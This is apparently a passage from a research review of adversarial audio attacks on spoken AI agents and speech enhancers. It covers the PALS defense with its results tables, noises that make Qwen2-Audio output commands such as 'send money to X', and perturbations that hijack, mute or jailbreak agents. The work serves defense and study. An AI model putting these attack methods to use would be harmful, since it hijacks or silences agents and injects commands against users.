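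The defended agent is modelled on Moshi, which listens and speaks at the same time. It uses a codec like Mimi, which produces 12.5 latent vectors per second and encodes each as eight codes, one from each of eight codebooks. A language model with 7 billion parameters continues the conversation from these codes. The microphone is always on, and the agent answers in speech without first writing a transcript, so there is no text to check for a hidden command.

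The attacker knows the whole system but may use only perturbations that the hearing model classifies as inaudible. Shamsaie and Modarressi define this set as

$$\mathcal{P}_x(\eta) = \left\{\delta : |(D\delta)_{f,k}|^2 \le \eta^2\,\theta_x(f,k)\ \text{for every frame } f \text{ and bin } k\right\}$$

Here D is the short-time Fourier transform and θₓ is the masking threshold of the original recording x, expressed as a power. θₓ comes from the same MPEG-1 model that DOMPTEUR uses. η sets how close the perturbation may come to the threshold, and in decibels the limit is Δ = 20·log₁₀ η. At Δ = 0 the perturbation may reach the threshold in every bin, and at Δ = −20 it must stay at least 20 dB below it.

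Training uses two kinds of noise. The first is added sound whose average power in each bin is proportional to the masking threshold. Because it is random, it exceeds its average power in about 37% of bins, so it is only roughly confined to the attacker's range. The second goes into the latent vectors, just before the codec looks up the codebook entries. It is stronger in the directions in which vectors assigned to the same entry naturally vary. The training objective is

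$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}} + 4 \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, p_{\text{noisy}}\big)$$

The first term is the usual training loss. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the agent's output probabilities differ between clean and noisy input, so training penalizes the agent when noise changes its response.

Shamsaie and Modarressi tested three attacks at Δ = 0. A hijack makes the agent give a response the attacker chose, a mute attack silences the agent, and a jailbreak puts a computed sound before a harmful spoken request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the WER on clean input.

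| Defense | Hijack | Mute | Jailbreak | Hijack in a simulated room | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 88.4% | 76.2% | 46.3% | 7.4% |
| Ordinary noise in training | 41.5% | 39.8% | 33.0% | 21.7% | 8.3% |
| Denoiser in front | 53.7% | 49.2% | 44.6% | 18.9% | 7.9% |
| Noise added during use | 28.9% | 26.1% | 24.4% | 15.2% | 9.8% |
| Training on attacks | 19.4% | 17.2% | 15.8% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
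| PALS | 8.3% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.7% | 7.7% |

PALS had the lowest success rate for every attack and the smallest increase in WER. Whisper produced the transcriptions, so the WER presumably measures how clearly the agent speaks rather than how well it understands its user. An automatic estimate of speech quality fell by 2.3%, from 3.91 to 3.82.

The masking threshold accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers left out the noise shaped by the threshold, hijacks succeeded 14.9% of the time. That is nearly twice the full method's rate, but still a large drop from 91.7%. The success rate was 13.6% with latent noise of equal strength in all directions, and 12.7% without the divergence term.

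PALS suits large models better than retraining them from scratch on filtered speech. The researchers continued training an already trained agent on 3,118 hours of conversation, which took about five days on 32 graphics processors. PALS made this training about 1.4 times as long, while training on attacks made it 3.4 times as long. PALS adds no computation when the agent is in use.

A variant of PALS comes with a mathematical guarantee. It runs each decision 1,000 times with different random noise in the latent vectors and takes the most common answer. If p is a cautious lower estimate of how often the noise leads to that answer, and σ is the strength of the noise, then no change to the latent vectors smaller than

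$$R = \sigma \cdot z(p)$$

can alter the decision. Here z(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. Even if all 1,000 runs agree, p can be at most 0.9931, so with σ = 0.25 the largest possible radius is 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.616. The guarantee covered 47% of decisions at a radius of 0.5.

In terms of sound, the guarantee covers only attacks at least 26 dB or so below the masking threshold, or one four-hundredth of the maximum power that is inaudible according to the hearing model. This figure is an estimate, because it depends on measurements of how strongly the encoder amplifies small changes. The attacks the researchers tested, from −20 to 0 dB relative to the threshold, were all too strong for the guarantee to cover, so the evidence that PALS stops attacks just below the threshold is purely experimental.

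That evidence has a weakness, because Shamsaie and Modarressi got gradients through the codebooks with a shortcut that treats choosing an entry as if it changed nothing. The same shortcut made codecs seem more robust than they were in Prescott and colleagues' tests, which included Mimi. Shamsaie and Modarressi's attack still hijacked the undefended agent 91.7% of the time, and with 1,000 steps and five restarts it was more thorough than the one Prescott and colleagues used. But the latent noise in PALS trains the model specifically to tolerate changes of codebook entry, so an attack that better approximates the choice of entry might succeed more than 8.3% of the time.

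PALS and the filter are both meant to stop perturbations that people can't hear, and neither comes with a guarantee about audible ones. Unlike Eisenhofer and colleagues, Shamsaie and Modarressi never let the attacker exceed the threshold, so their results don't show whether an attacker would need to exceed it by 3 dB or 30 dB, or whether people would notice the attacks that still worked. The defined set of perturbations also leaves out sounds that are inaudible for reasons other than masking, such as those used in the near-ultrasound attacks by Ling and colleagues.

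### Noise that a model treats as a command

Audible attacks on audio language models can be simple. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) computed short noises that make Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen", "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" or "Hey Qwen, send money to X". The noises lasted two or four seconds, with a peak amplitude of 1% or 10% of full scale. For all 12 combinations of phrase, duration and amplitude, the model produced the exact target in each of ten runs. However, it only output text and was not connected to a calendar or bank account.

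The noises also worked when played through the air. The researchers played one on a laptop and recorded it with a phone. The attack succeeded every time if they had randomly shifted the noise in time, mixed in other noise and blanked out some of its frequencies while computing it, and never succeeded without these steps. The noise produced "Hey Qwen" every time, even when they told the model to ignore background noise.

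The team calls these noises stealthy but used no masking threshold and reports no listening test, and the file contained no speech or music to mask them. Someone in a quiet room would probably hear the louder ones, whose peaks were only 20 dB below the file's maximum level, and might take them for a faulty loudspeaker. A psychoacoustic filter would pass the strongest components of the noises because those are audible. It would stop the attack only if removing the rest ruined the pattern, and an attacker who knew about the filter could design the noise with that in mind.

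Sadasivan and colleagues tried some simple defenses against the noise for "Hey Qwen". Passing it through EnCodec stopped the attack completely at up to 12 kilobits per second and half the time at 24. Software that removes steady background noise was less reliable. At full strength it stopped the recorded version but only 30% of attempts with the original file, and at lower strengths it stopped neither. The attack had not been designed to withstand any of these defenses, and the researchers expect an attacker could adapt to them.

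### Can another network clean the audio first?

Speech enhancers and denoisers are networks that try to recover clean speech from a noisy recording. A developer could put one in front of a recognizer instead of a psychoacoustic filter, and would not need a hearing model. But the denoiser in Shamsaie and Modarressi's comparison let 53.7% of hijacks through. Denoisers also do badly against some attacks that were not designed to defeat them. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), Whisper's WER on attacked recordings was still 96.8% after denoising.

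Diffusion models, which add random noise and then remove it step by step, did better in that test, with a WER of 21.6%, but they can damage ordinary speech. *TransferBreaker* ran audio through one such model before passing it to Whisper, and reports a WER of 29.4% on unaltered Portuguese speech and 54.4% on attacked speech. The paper's own defense had a WER of 15.1% on the unaltered speech.

Attackers can also target the enhancer itself. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) adapted psychoacoustic hiding to make an enhancer output a different sentence from the one in the recording. They computed the masking threshold with the code published for DOMPTEUR. They attacked 100 recordings, transcribed the enhancer's output with five versions of Whisper and compared the transcripts with the attacker's sentence, so a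 low word error rate (WER) means the attack succeeded.

| Allowance over the threshold | Enhancer that maps noisy to clean speech directly | Diffusion enhancer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 20% | 71% |
| 20 dB | 20% | 80% |
| 10 dB | 49% | 115% |
| 0 dB | 137% | not reported |

(All these attacks had the same limit on total energy.)

The direct enhancer was easy to control when the perturbation could exceed the threshold by 20 dB, but not when the perturbation had to stay near or below the threshold. The first attacks on Kaldi showed the same pattern, but most of those at 0 dB eventually worked with more steps. The attack on the enhancers ran for only 150 steps. The diffusion enhancer was more robust, partly because it makes random choices each time it runs. When the researchers fixed those choices and put no limits on the perturbation, the WER fell from 47% to 27%, which means the attack worked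 better.

Garbling speech takes much less noise than replacing it. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) kept their perturbations at least 12 dB below the masking threshold and also modelled temporal masking. They could still make all four denoisers they attacked turn clear speech into gibberish, although the attack failed more often on one because its gradients became too large to use. The attacks worked even on recordings with almost no background noise.

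Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers then judged attacks made with an even stricter limit. They could follow the attacked recordings reasonably well before denoising but understood almost nothing afterwards. In an ABX test, they told attacked and original recordings apart 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. With so few people and only 12 pairs of recordings, the test could easily have missed a small audible difference.

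Schwarzer and colleagues had less success inserting a particular sentence. Automatic measures suggested that the attack worked, but the sentence was barely audible in the output. This fits the results of Makarov and colleagues, whose successful attacks could exceed the threshold by 10 dB or more. With a denoiser in front of a voice assistant, an inaudible attack might block the owner's commands, but planting a new command would probably require louder noise.

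A developer who combines an enhancer with a psychoacoustic filter would have to put the filter first. If an attacker makes the enhancer produce a false command, the command comes out as ordinary speech, and a filter placed after the enhancer would let it through.
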